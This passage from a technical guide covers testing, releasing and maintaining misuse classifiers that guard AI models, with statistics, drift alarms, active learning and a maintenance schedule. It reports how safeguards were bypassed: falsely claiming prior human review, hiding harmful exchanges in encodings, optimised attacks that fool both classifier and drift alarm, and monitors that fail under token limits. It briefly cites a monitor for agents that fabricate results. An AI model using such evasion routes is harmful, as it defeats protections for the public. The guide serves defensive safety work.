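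Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought false positives back to about 5 percent and revealed large gaps in recall. For one attack on the model Llama 3, the detector had an AUC of 0.92 but caught only 0.2 percent of attempts. For the same attack on Llama 2, recall rose from 11 to 100 percent as the false positive rate went from 5.4 to 7.6 percent. An AUC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no provider would use. The figures to report before a release are recall for each kind of abuse and the false positive rate on real traffic, both at the threshold that will go live.

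### Anthropic's test of rapid retraining

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test of whether training a classifier on generated variants of past jailbreaks helps it block later ones. The data were about 16,000 prompts from an exercise in which 405 invited testers tried to get past an early version of the Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic split the prompts into two halves by date and trained a classifier on variants of the jailbreaks in the earlier half. On the later half, the success rate of attacks fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent.

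False positives rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent on a set of graduate-level biology questions, probably because the new classifier blocked general biology more often. Both figures are far above the rate for ordinary traffic, since nearly all such questions are close to what the classifier is meant to block. Anthropic expected generating more harmless examples from advanced biology to reduce these errors, but didn't report testing this.

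Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours. Deploying it could add days. Anthropic therefore planned on 1 to 10 days for changes to existing classifiers, and weeks to months for attacks that require a new design.

Splitting the prompts by date gives better evidence than splitting them at random, but both halves come from the same exercise. The testers worked under the same rules against the same prototype, which Anthropic says refused too many harmless requests. Some testers may have contributed to both halves, and because the published result isn't broken down by tester, readers can't tell how much of the fall came from the classifier recognising a tester's habits. The second-half prompts were also aimed at the old classifier. Replaying them shows what would have happened if the attackers hadn't noticed the update, but a real attacker who is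 blocked will try something else.

Later results are mixed. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it knew of no public jailbreak since May 2025 that worked on most dangerous questions. Its bounty programme and outside testers had found some privately, and the company had fixed all but the latest. These jailbreaks "took longer to remediate than we had hoped", though Anthropic does not say how long they took. Since training takes less than an hour, the delay presumably came from finding a fix that worked, testing it and deploying it.

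### How many cases a result rests on

If a safeguard's true recall is r, the chance that it catches n independent cases in a row is rⁿ. The lowest recall still compatible with a perfect result, at 95 percent confidence, is the value for which rⁿ = 0.05. For 20 cases,

r = 0.05^(1/20) = 0.86.

| Independent cases, all caught | Lowest plausible recall |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 20 | 86% |
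| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

A single miss among the 20 lowers the bound from 86 to 78 percent.

The 400 romance-scam transcripts come from one campaign, so they count as roughly one case. If the safeguard catches them all, the 95 percent lower confidence bound on its recall is about 5 percent, whereas treating the transcripts as independent would put it above 99 percent. Adding the four earlier campaigns raises the bound only to 55 percent, even if the safeguard catches all five when each is held out in turn.

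Transcripts from several campaigns are worth something in between. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of independent items as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of items, m is the number in each group, and ρ runs from 0, if items in a group are no more alike than any others, to 1, if they are interchangeable. Five campaigns with 80 transcripts each and a ρ of 0.5 are worth about ten independent transcripts.

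To show with 95 percent confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.001 percent, staff need to test about 300,000 harmless exchanges without a single false flag. One false flag raises the requirement to about 474,000. Staff can run the classifier on 300,000 random exchanges and read only the ones it flags, which would be about 150 if it flags 0.05 percent of them. The sample should come from many different users, because the classifier may treat a thousand questions from one biologist the same way.

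Few providers will have 59 independent cases of one kind of abuse. They can often still show that an update is better than the old version by running both on the same cases and looking only at those where the results differ. Suppose the versions disagree on ten campaigns, and the new one catches nine of them. If the two were equally good, the new one would catch nine or more about 1 percent of the time. The provider would know that recall had improved, but not whether it was 70 or 90 percent.

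### Fresh attacks

People who wrote or read the training examples tend to attack the classifier in ways those examples already cover. So before release, someone who hasn't seen the training data has to attack it, using the policy and a list of forbidden outcomes.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes safeguard testing by American and British government institutes. The testers received pre-release prototypes, model versions with different levels of protection, and the classifiers' scores. They found that falsely claiming a human had already reviewed the content could get a request past the classifier, and Anthropic patched this. They also found a jailbreak that hid whole harmful exchanges in an encoding. Anthropic restructured the safeguards to address the whole class of attack rather than only training on that example.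 A narrower patch would probably have passed a test that replayed the original attack but failed against a different encoding.

Testers who can see scores have an advantage over ordinary attackers, so some of their successes would be hard to repeat from outside, but attackers have more time. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. When safeguards can be broken this quickly, the amount of work required is more informative than whether anyone succeeded. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* proposes estimating the effort an attacker would need. Where testing a system's components together is impractical, it suggests testing them separately and combining the results. Estimates of effort should count only genuine attempts to break the safeguard. Cunningham and colleagues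 left out testers whose refusal rate was 5 percent or less, because some participants might have been using their free access for other things.

Replaying stored attacks is a useful supplement, but the results can depend on the current date, which many system prompts contain. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) replayed 786 successful jailbreaks with the original date, and every one produced exactly the same reply. Changing only the date to another plausible one caused up to 32 percent of them to fail. Some dates far from the present also raised a small model's refusals of safe prompts from 6 percent to about 20 percent. A provider that replays March's attacks in June could therefore mistake the effect of the new date for an improvement from its update. It should test the old and new versions with the same date, and repeat the comparison with several others.

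### The release checklist

Staff should write down the passing score for each check before they see any results, because otherwise they will be tempted to accept whatever the new version achieves.

| Check | What failure looks like | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Later cases, held out of training | High recall on old campaigns and low recall on new ones | The classifier learned the wording of earlier groups |
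| Fresh attacks | Testers get through quickly with a framing absent from the training data | It learned particular disguises and misses the request behind them |
| Benign neighbours | It flags the novelist and the fraud trainer | It learned the topic |
| Ordinary traffic, by language and profession | The average is low, but translators or Portuguese speakers draw many flags | It learned a vocabulary or language that was common in the cases |
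| Old threats | Recall falls on abuse that the previous version caught | The new examples crowded out an older pattern, or the threshold moved |
| Shadow deployment | It flags far more than the offline tests predicted, often from one product | It learned a format that the test data lacked |
| Staged release | Complaints and successful appeals rise among accounts with the update | It blocks legitimate work that the reviewers had also misread |
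| Rollback | The problem continues after the old version returns | The cause lies outside the classifier, for example in edited policy text |

Testing an update against old threats is easy to neglect when attention is on the latest case. Sangfor's system blocks any release that scores more than five points lower on an earlier threat. Tehabsim and colleagues show why such a limit is necessary. Their main detector compares each prompt with a bank of known examples, and they replaced 200 of the bank's 800 malicious examples with examples of a single attack. On the Llama 3 model, recall for that attack rose from 0.2 to 100 percent, while average recall for 11 other kinds of attack fell from 78.5 to 72.7 percent. On Mistral, average recall for the other kinds fell from 47.2 to 9.5 percent, and detection of the targeted attack also got worse. A classifier retrained on all its data may lose less.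 The acceptable loss also depends on the harm, since a five-point drop in recall may be tolerable for spam but not for biological weapons.

Shadow deployment reveals patterns in live traffic that test designers did not anticipate. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for signs that an AI agent has fabricated its results. One of its rules flags repeated boilerplate. On its first live run in shadow mode, the rule flagged a star-rating field that about ten legitimate sources shared. It would have done so every day, so the developers changed it before the monitor could affect anything. The monitor then raised no flags for 26 days, which is reassuring about false alarms but does not show that it can detect fabrication.

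Shadow deployment of a misuse classifier also can't show how attackers will adapt, because they can't react to decisions that have no effect. The old classifier keeps blocking requests during the trial, which cuts short some conversations the new one would have scored. A week is a sensible minimum for most updates, because traffic differs between working days and weekends. For small professions, the trial has to last until the sample is large enough.

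A staged release applies the new version to a small share of accounts first. Staff should assign whole accounts at random and keep linked accounts together where they can. If the version changed from one request to the next, an attacker could retry until the old one answered. With 1 percent of the running example's traffic, the update would handle 100,000 exchanges a day and be expected to produce about 50 false flags, enough for staff to notice if the actual number is several times higher. The same share would contain only about one abusive exchange a day, so a staged release is almost useless for measuring recall. It also leaves the other 99 percent of accounts with the old weakness. When that weakness could help someone build a weapon, the provider should shorten or skip the stages and accept more false alarms.

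To roll back an update, a provider has to restore the old classifier along with its threshold, policy text and input format. A probe works only with the version of the assistant it was trained on, so a provider that has replaced both the probe and the assistant may have to restore both. A rollback also reopens the gap that the update closed, and staff may need a temporary filter until a corrected version is ready. They should try the rollback procedure once before release.

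After release, someone has to check that the classifier is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its human-feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. Testing recall would not have exposed this, because the classifiers themselves were not faulty. Anthropic's February report describes a suitable check, which sends identical test prompts to its own service and two cloud platforms and verifies that each blocks the same content. The check can only find gaps on the platforms included in it.

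## Maintaining the safeguards as abuse and normal use change

Release tests measure a classifier on past traffic, and its performance can decline quickly afterwards. *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Chen, Ding and Wagner, 2023) reports that the F1 score of a classifier trained on one year of apps fell from 0.99 to 0.76 after six months of new ones. Use of an AI assistant won't change on the same timetable, but it changes for similar reasons, as attackers try new methods and honest users find new uses for the product.

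### Three kinds of change

*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of someone who reads property news to find a flat. If the site hires a new editor, the writing style changes, but the same topics remain relevant to the reader. If a housing crisis brings more articles about homes and fewer about holiday cottages, a larger share of the articles is relevant. If the reader buys a flat and starts planning a holiday, an article that was relevant last week no longer is. Only this last change is real concept drift, in which the correct label for the same input changes.

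For a misuse classifier, let x be an exchange and y its correct label.

| What changes | Example | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs, p(x) | The assistant launches in Brazil, and many more requests arrive in Portuguese | More errors, if the training data held little Portuguese | Add Portuguese examples and measure errors by language |
| The share of abuse, p(y) | A scam group arrives from another provider, and abusive exchanges rise from 100 to 500 a day | The order of the scores stays right, but each score now implies a higher probability of abuse | Estimate the base rate again and adjust the thresholds |
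| The meaning of the same input, p(y given x) | A dating coach publishes a template with the romance scammers' header, and thousands of honest people use it | A strong sign of fraud becomes a weak one | Label new examples and retrain |

The third change can be impossible to see in the traffic, in which case only new labels can reveal it. When the provider revised its guideline on false dating personas, some requests became violations even though what users wrote had not changed.

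### When the number of flags falls

In the running example, an assistant handles 10 million exchanges a day and its classifier flags 5,090, of which 90 are abusive. If the daily flags drop to 4,000, most of the fall must come from a change in legitimate traffic or in the classifier itself. An end to all abuse would lower the count by only 90, and chance typically moves it by about 70 from day to day. The drop therefore doesn't show that abuse has fallen by a fifth.

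The number of flags that reviewers confirm is more informative. If they check as many flags as before but confirm 30 a day instead of 90, there may be less abuse, attackers may have found a way past the classifier, or the classifier may be broken.

| Check | Less abuse | Successful evasion | Broken detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send known abusive prompts through the live system | Caught | Caught | Missed |
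| Count exchanges that received a valid score | Normal | Normal | Often low |
| Have testers try new attacks | Mostly caught | Some get through easily | Most get through |
| Compare reports from victims, police and other companies | Fewer cases involve this provider | As many or more | As many or more |

Random audits of unflagged traffic help only where abuse is fairly common. If 1 in 100,000 exchanges is abusive, an audit of 10,000 exchanges would usually find no abuse in any of the three situations.

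*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) describes how a detector can break without an error message. If a provider uses a reasoning model as a monitor and limits how much it can write, the model's hidden reasoning may use up the limit before it gives a score. Software that requires a number may then record a default value. With a limit of 16 tokens, three older models (OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) gave no valid score for any of 100 prompts.

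For o3, half of the replies to simple harmless prompts contained a valid score at a limit of 46 tokens. Harmful prompts with an attack suffix needed a limit of 117 tokens to reach the same rate, though they were also longer, which may explain part of the difference. At a limit of 80, the monitor would therefore work on most simple harmless prompts and fail on most of these attacks. The software should record an empty reply as a failure, and staff should include attacks in the prompts they use to check the system.

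### Alarms based on the classifier's scores

Reviewers' labels can take days or weeks, so Leong also tested an alarm that needs no labels. It compares the classifier's last 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference set of scores. For every possible score, it calculates the share of each set at or below that value. If 98 percent of the reference scores but only 75 percent of the recent ones are at or below 0.1, the shares differ by 0.23 at that point. The alarm sounds when the largest such difference, called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, exceeds a threshold that streams of harmless prompts rarely reach.

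The main tests covered four classifiers and five kinds of change, including paraphrased requests, mixed languages and real jailbreaks. Each run consisted of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from the changed set. In 86.8 percent of 800 runs, the alarm sounded after the change and stayed silent on a matching stream with no change. In the other runs, it sounded too early or also sounded on the unchanged stream. With the shorter window, successful detection took about 40 prompts on average.

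These results show that the alarm can detect a constructed change in scores, but not that it can detect a loss of accuracy. The new prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, so a classifier that correctly gave the new prompts high scores would still set off the alarm.

A classifier can also fail without setting off the alarm. Leong tested 22 attacks optimised to make one classifier score harmful prompts as safe. Most of the attacks' scores looked like those of harmless prompts, and the alarm missed them in 38 of 40 runs.

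A second classifier can help here, because the attacks were designed to fool only the first. Among 49 attack prompts that the first classifier scored as safe, one alternative classifier disagreed strongly on 37 and another on 46. However, 5 percent of ordinary inputs also exceed the threshold for strong disagreement, which would mean about 500,000 disagreements a day in the running example. A provider can therefore use disagreement to choose what to examine next, but not as a reason to refuse a request.

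The alarm also needs a large change in traffic to sound reliably. In simulations, changed prompts had to make up at least 20 percent of traffic for the alarm to sound in 80 percent of runs. In the running example, 0.001 percent of exchanges are abusive, so abuse could increase ten-thousandfold without reliably triggering it. The alarm is better suited to detecting a new product, a new group of users or a software fault.

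Ordinary variety in harmless prompts can trigger the alarm too. Leong ran one classifier on harmless prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing, and the false alarm rate rose from 4.3 to 23.4 percent. Recalibrating the threshold on representative traffic brought the rate down to 2.6 percent. A provider should therefore set thresholds separately for each classifier and product. It should also have someone approve each new reference set, because if the sets are replaced automatically, slowly growing abuse could become part of the baseline.

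### Retraining when inputs look unusual

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) goes further by using unusual inputs to trigger retraining. Its classifier turns each prompt into a list of numbers and measures its distance from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt in the training data. If the smaller of these two distances is greater than it is for 99 percent of training prompts, the system treats the prompt as a possible new attack and updates the classifier.

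The trigger recognised 992 of 1,050 prompts from ten known kinds of jailbreak. Its published precision implies that it also flagged between 3 and 4 percent of ordinary prompts, which would be more than 300,000 a day in the running example. The classifier then reached its best protection against each attack after a median of two updates.

But those updates used only jailbreaks. One of the ten kinds of jailbreak translates a harmful request into Zulu. A classifier trained on harmful Zulu prompts and no harmless ones may learn to block anything written in Zulu. The researchers checked for lost accuracy only on ordinary prompts, so they couldn't have detected this mistake.

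Harmful requests don't always look unusual, either. Ming and colleagues ran AdaptiveGuard on the six threats they had used to test Sangfor's system. Its trigger didn't fire on two of the three new harms, false territorial claims and physically dangerous misinformation, which were written in ordinary language. AdaptiveGuard's F1 scores on these two were 18.8 and 70.1 out of 100, compared with about 99 for Sangfor's updated classifier. The trigger fired on the other four threats but marked only 20 to 60 percent of the examples as unusual.

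Sangfor instead looks for conversations with unusual meanings. Its system represents each conversation as an embedding and calculates the average distance to the ten most similar training examples. It keeps a conversation if this distance is greater than that of 99 percent of the training examples, then groups these conversations by similarity. When a group reaches 30 conversations, staff decide whether it represents a new harm, a harmless change in use or noise. Once the classifier has trained on a new harm, similar conversations no longer count as unusual.

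The comparison tested whole updates, so it doesn't show how well the clustering works by itself. Sangfor still learns of most new harms from customers. Requiring at least 30 conversations would also miss a lone actor working on a pathogen, and a new romance scam might be too similar in meaning to the love letters in the training data to count as unusual. Finding both still requires tips and investigations.

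### Choosing what reviewers label

Reviewers can label only a tiny share of traffic, so a provider has to choose the examples whose labels would most improve the classifier. This is called active learning, and the best evidence on how much it helps comes from malware detection.

In *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015), Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues retrained a classifier every week on files that people had submitted to VirusTotal, a site that scans files with many antivirus programs. At a false positive rate of 0.5 percent, the classifier caught 72 percent of malware without reviewers, 77 percent with 10 reviews a day and 89 percent with 80, after which more reviews added little.

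The gain depended on which files the reviewer saw. The usual method picks the files the classifier is least certain about. Miller and colleagues instead picked the highest-scoring files among those the system would otherwise have labelled harmless, since a review could correct a label only by finding malware. They also gave each "harmless" verdict from the reviewer ten times the normal weight in training, so that the far more numerous automatic labels wouldn't outweigh it. Their full set of techniques caught 17 percentage points more malware than the usual method at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent.

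Chen and colleagues chose to label apps that didn't fit neatly among the examples already labelled, such as those whose closest matches included both malware and harmless apps. The table compares their method with a simpler classifier that was given labels for the apps it was least certain about. It shows the share of malware each missed in the following months.

| Apps labelled per month | 2013–2018: simpler method | 2013–2018: new method | 2020–2021: simpler method | 2020–2021: new method |
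|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17% | 15% | 49% | 28% |
| 100 | 15% | 14% | 43% | 27% |
| 200 | 14% | 9% | 40% | 28% |
| 400 | 13% | 8% | 35% | 21% |

A better way of choosing which cases to label can help more than labeling more cases. On the later data, the new method with 50 labels a month missed less than the simpler one with 400. But increasing the new method's labels from 50 to 200 didn't help there, so a provider should check whether extra reviews help before hiring more reviewers.

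A classifier's performance can depend on which samples are chosen for labelling. In June 2014, both classifiers missed every sample of a ransomware family called Mecor, which made up nearly half of the malware they missed. The new method selected some Mecor samples for labelling that month, and its F1 score recovered from 0.83 to 0.94 in July. The simpler method never selected any, probably because it had classified them as harmless with high confidence, and it performed poorly for the rest of the year.

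Both studies used antivirus verdicts from later scans in place of reviewers, so the labels were unrealistically prompt and accurate. When Miller and colleagues made the simulated reviewer miss 10 percent of malware and label 5 percent of harmless files as malware, the detection rate fell from 89 to 82 percent. Misuse reviewers may make more mistakes than that when the abuse is visible only in an account's activity as a whole.

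Newer methods are designed to need fewer labels. *ActDroid* (2024) used active learning to train malware classifiers with up to 76 percent less labelled data. It also found that developers can choose the wrong model if their tests assume that labels arrive immediately when in practice they arrive late. *CITADEL* (2025) learns from both labelled and unlabelled apps, because analysts can't label the nearly 300,000 new malware samples that appear each month. Providers should be careful about letting a classifier supply its own labels, though. Chen and colleagues cite a malware detector that quickly corrupted itself this way.

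A provider that can review 80 exchanges a day for one classifier might spend 40 reviews on exchanges that score just below the threshold, 25 on exchanges unlike any earlier case and 15 on random ones. The random exchanges will almost never be abusive, but they keep the training data up to date with how honest users behave.

### Continued training or a fresh start

The provider can use the new labels to continue training the current classifier, or it can retrain the base model on all its cases. Continued training takes less compute and gives new cases more influence. Chen and colleagues explain that a month's new labels can be less than 1 percent of the training data. But the current classifier already handles most of the old examples, so its largest errors are on the new ones, and those errors produce the largest corrections.

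Continued training did better in most comparisons, but not all. In one exception, with 400 labels a month, a neural-network method missed 43 percent of the later malware when its training continued from month to month, but 30 percent when it was retrained from scratch each month.

The main risk of continued training is forgetting, in which learning new examples overwrites what the classifier needs for old ones. Yang and colleagues found that a classifier's F1 score on ordinary prompts was 80 percent after an update that changed all its weights, and 85 percent after one that trained only a small set of added weights. The gap may be more serious than it looks, because 640 of the 954 test prompts were unsafe, and a classifier that flagged everything would also score 80 percent if the score treats unsafe prompts as the positive class.

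They also updated one classifier on all ten jailbreaks in turn, and it blocked every test prompt. But they tested it on each attack right after training it on that attack, so the result doesn't show whether it still recognised the first attack after learning the tenth.

Retraining from scratch on all the cases, as Sangfor does, reduces this risk but takes more compute as the data grows. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) instead adds a separate classifier for each new threat and leaves the existing ones unchanged. Developers update only the router, which decides which classifier checks each request. The existing classifiers can't lose what they learned, but harmful requests may get through if the router sends them to the wrong classifier.

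Another option is to give recent cases more weight. One common formula gives a case that is j months old the weight

w = e^(−λj).

If λ is 0.116, a case loses half its weight every six months, and a two-year-old case counts for one sixteenth as much as a new one. This helps when old patterns have stopped. But Gama and colleagues warn that recent data aren't always the most relevant, especially when the data are noisy or old patterns return. A provider with only five romance-scam campaigns would have too little data left if it discounted most of them this heavily, so it could set a minimum weight of one half.

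For most misuse classifiers, a reasonable compromise is to continue training every two weeks on a mix of new and old cases and retrain from the base model every three months. Miller and colleagues found little benefit in retraining malware classifiers more often than about every two weeks. A new misuse method that threatens serious harm still justifies an immediate update.

### Retiring rules and cases

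Temporary filters and written rules are easy to add, and they can keep blocking honest users long after the abuse has ended. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, describe a way to track whether a rule still deserves trust. Their system leaves the classifier unchanged and gives it written rules based on users' reports of its mistakes. For each general rule, it counts the reports that support the rule (s) and those that contradict it (c), then calculates

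confidence = a low percentile of the distribution Beta(1 + s, 1 + c).

At the fifth percentile, a rule with one supporting report scores 0.22, and a rule with 20 scores 0.87. Five contradictions would lower the second rule's score to 0.64. The system ignores general rules whose confidence is too low, and it can require more confidence for rules that allow requests than for rules that block them. At each update, it rebuilds the whole set from all the reports, because adding rules to the existing set would leave many that overlap or contradict one another.

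These counts won't remove every outdated rule. A rule with hundreds of old successes needs many contradictions before its score falls much, and a rule that no longer matches anything receives no reports. Each temporary filter should therefore have an owner and an expiry date, perhaps 90 days after its release. The filter then stops blocking unless the owner can show recent evidence that it is still needed. For the most dangerous harms, a rule should stay until someone shows that removing it is safe.

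To test whether a rule can be removed, staff run the safeguards with and without it on recent traffic and on old attacks, then review every item whose outcome changes. Suppose the romance-scam header filter flagged 400 exchanges in the last 30 days. The retrained classifier also flags 12 of them, all fraudulent. Reviewers find that the other 388 come from people using the dating coach's template. Removing the filter would have prevented 388 false alarms without missing any of the fraud it caught. Before removing it, staff can run it for another month without blocking anything, in case the scammers come back.

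A rule that catches nothing may still be working, since attackers may have abandoned a method only because the rule blocks it. If the provider removes the rule, they may return to that method, as the spammers did in the game that Dalvi and colleagues simulated. The provider should therefore keep a test set with examples from every past campaign, including some campaigns it never uses for training. Staff run this test set before every release and before removing any rule. If recall on an old method falls, they can keep the rule or add examples of that method to the next training run.

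Confirmed cases are scarce, so age alone isn't a good reason to remove one from the training data. Staff should remove a case if its label proves wrong or if they no longer have permission to use it. If they have to delete the original text, they can keep a description of the misuse method and make up new examples based on it.

### A maintenance schedule

These intervals are starting points, and a provider should shorten them for severe harms.

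| When | Task | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour | Send known attacks and harmless prompts through every platform, and count missing scores | At once, if an attack gets through or scores are missing |
| Every day | Compare scores with the reference for each product and language | If the alarm persists after staff rule out a launch or a holiday |
| Every week | Label the selected exchanges, read new clusters and compare confirmed flags with outside reports | If a cluster shows a new harm, or confirmed flags fall and outside reports don't |
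| Every two weeks | Continue training, then run the release tests | If the new version loses recall on old attacks or flags more honest users |
| Every three months | Retrain from the base model, estimate the base rate again, commission fresh attacks and review expired filters | If a removal test shows that a filter no longer helps |
| With every new assistant model | Retrain the probes, reset the thresholds and repeat the refusal tests | Before release, if any result is worse than for the old model |
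| After every policy change | Relabel affected cases in the training and test sets | Before the next retraining |
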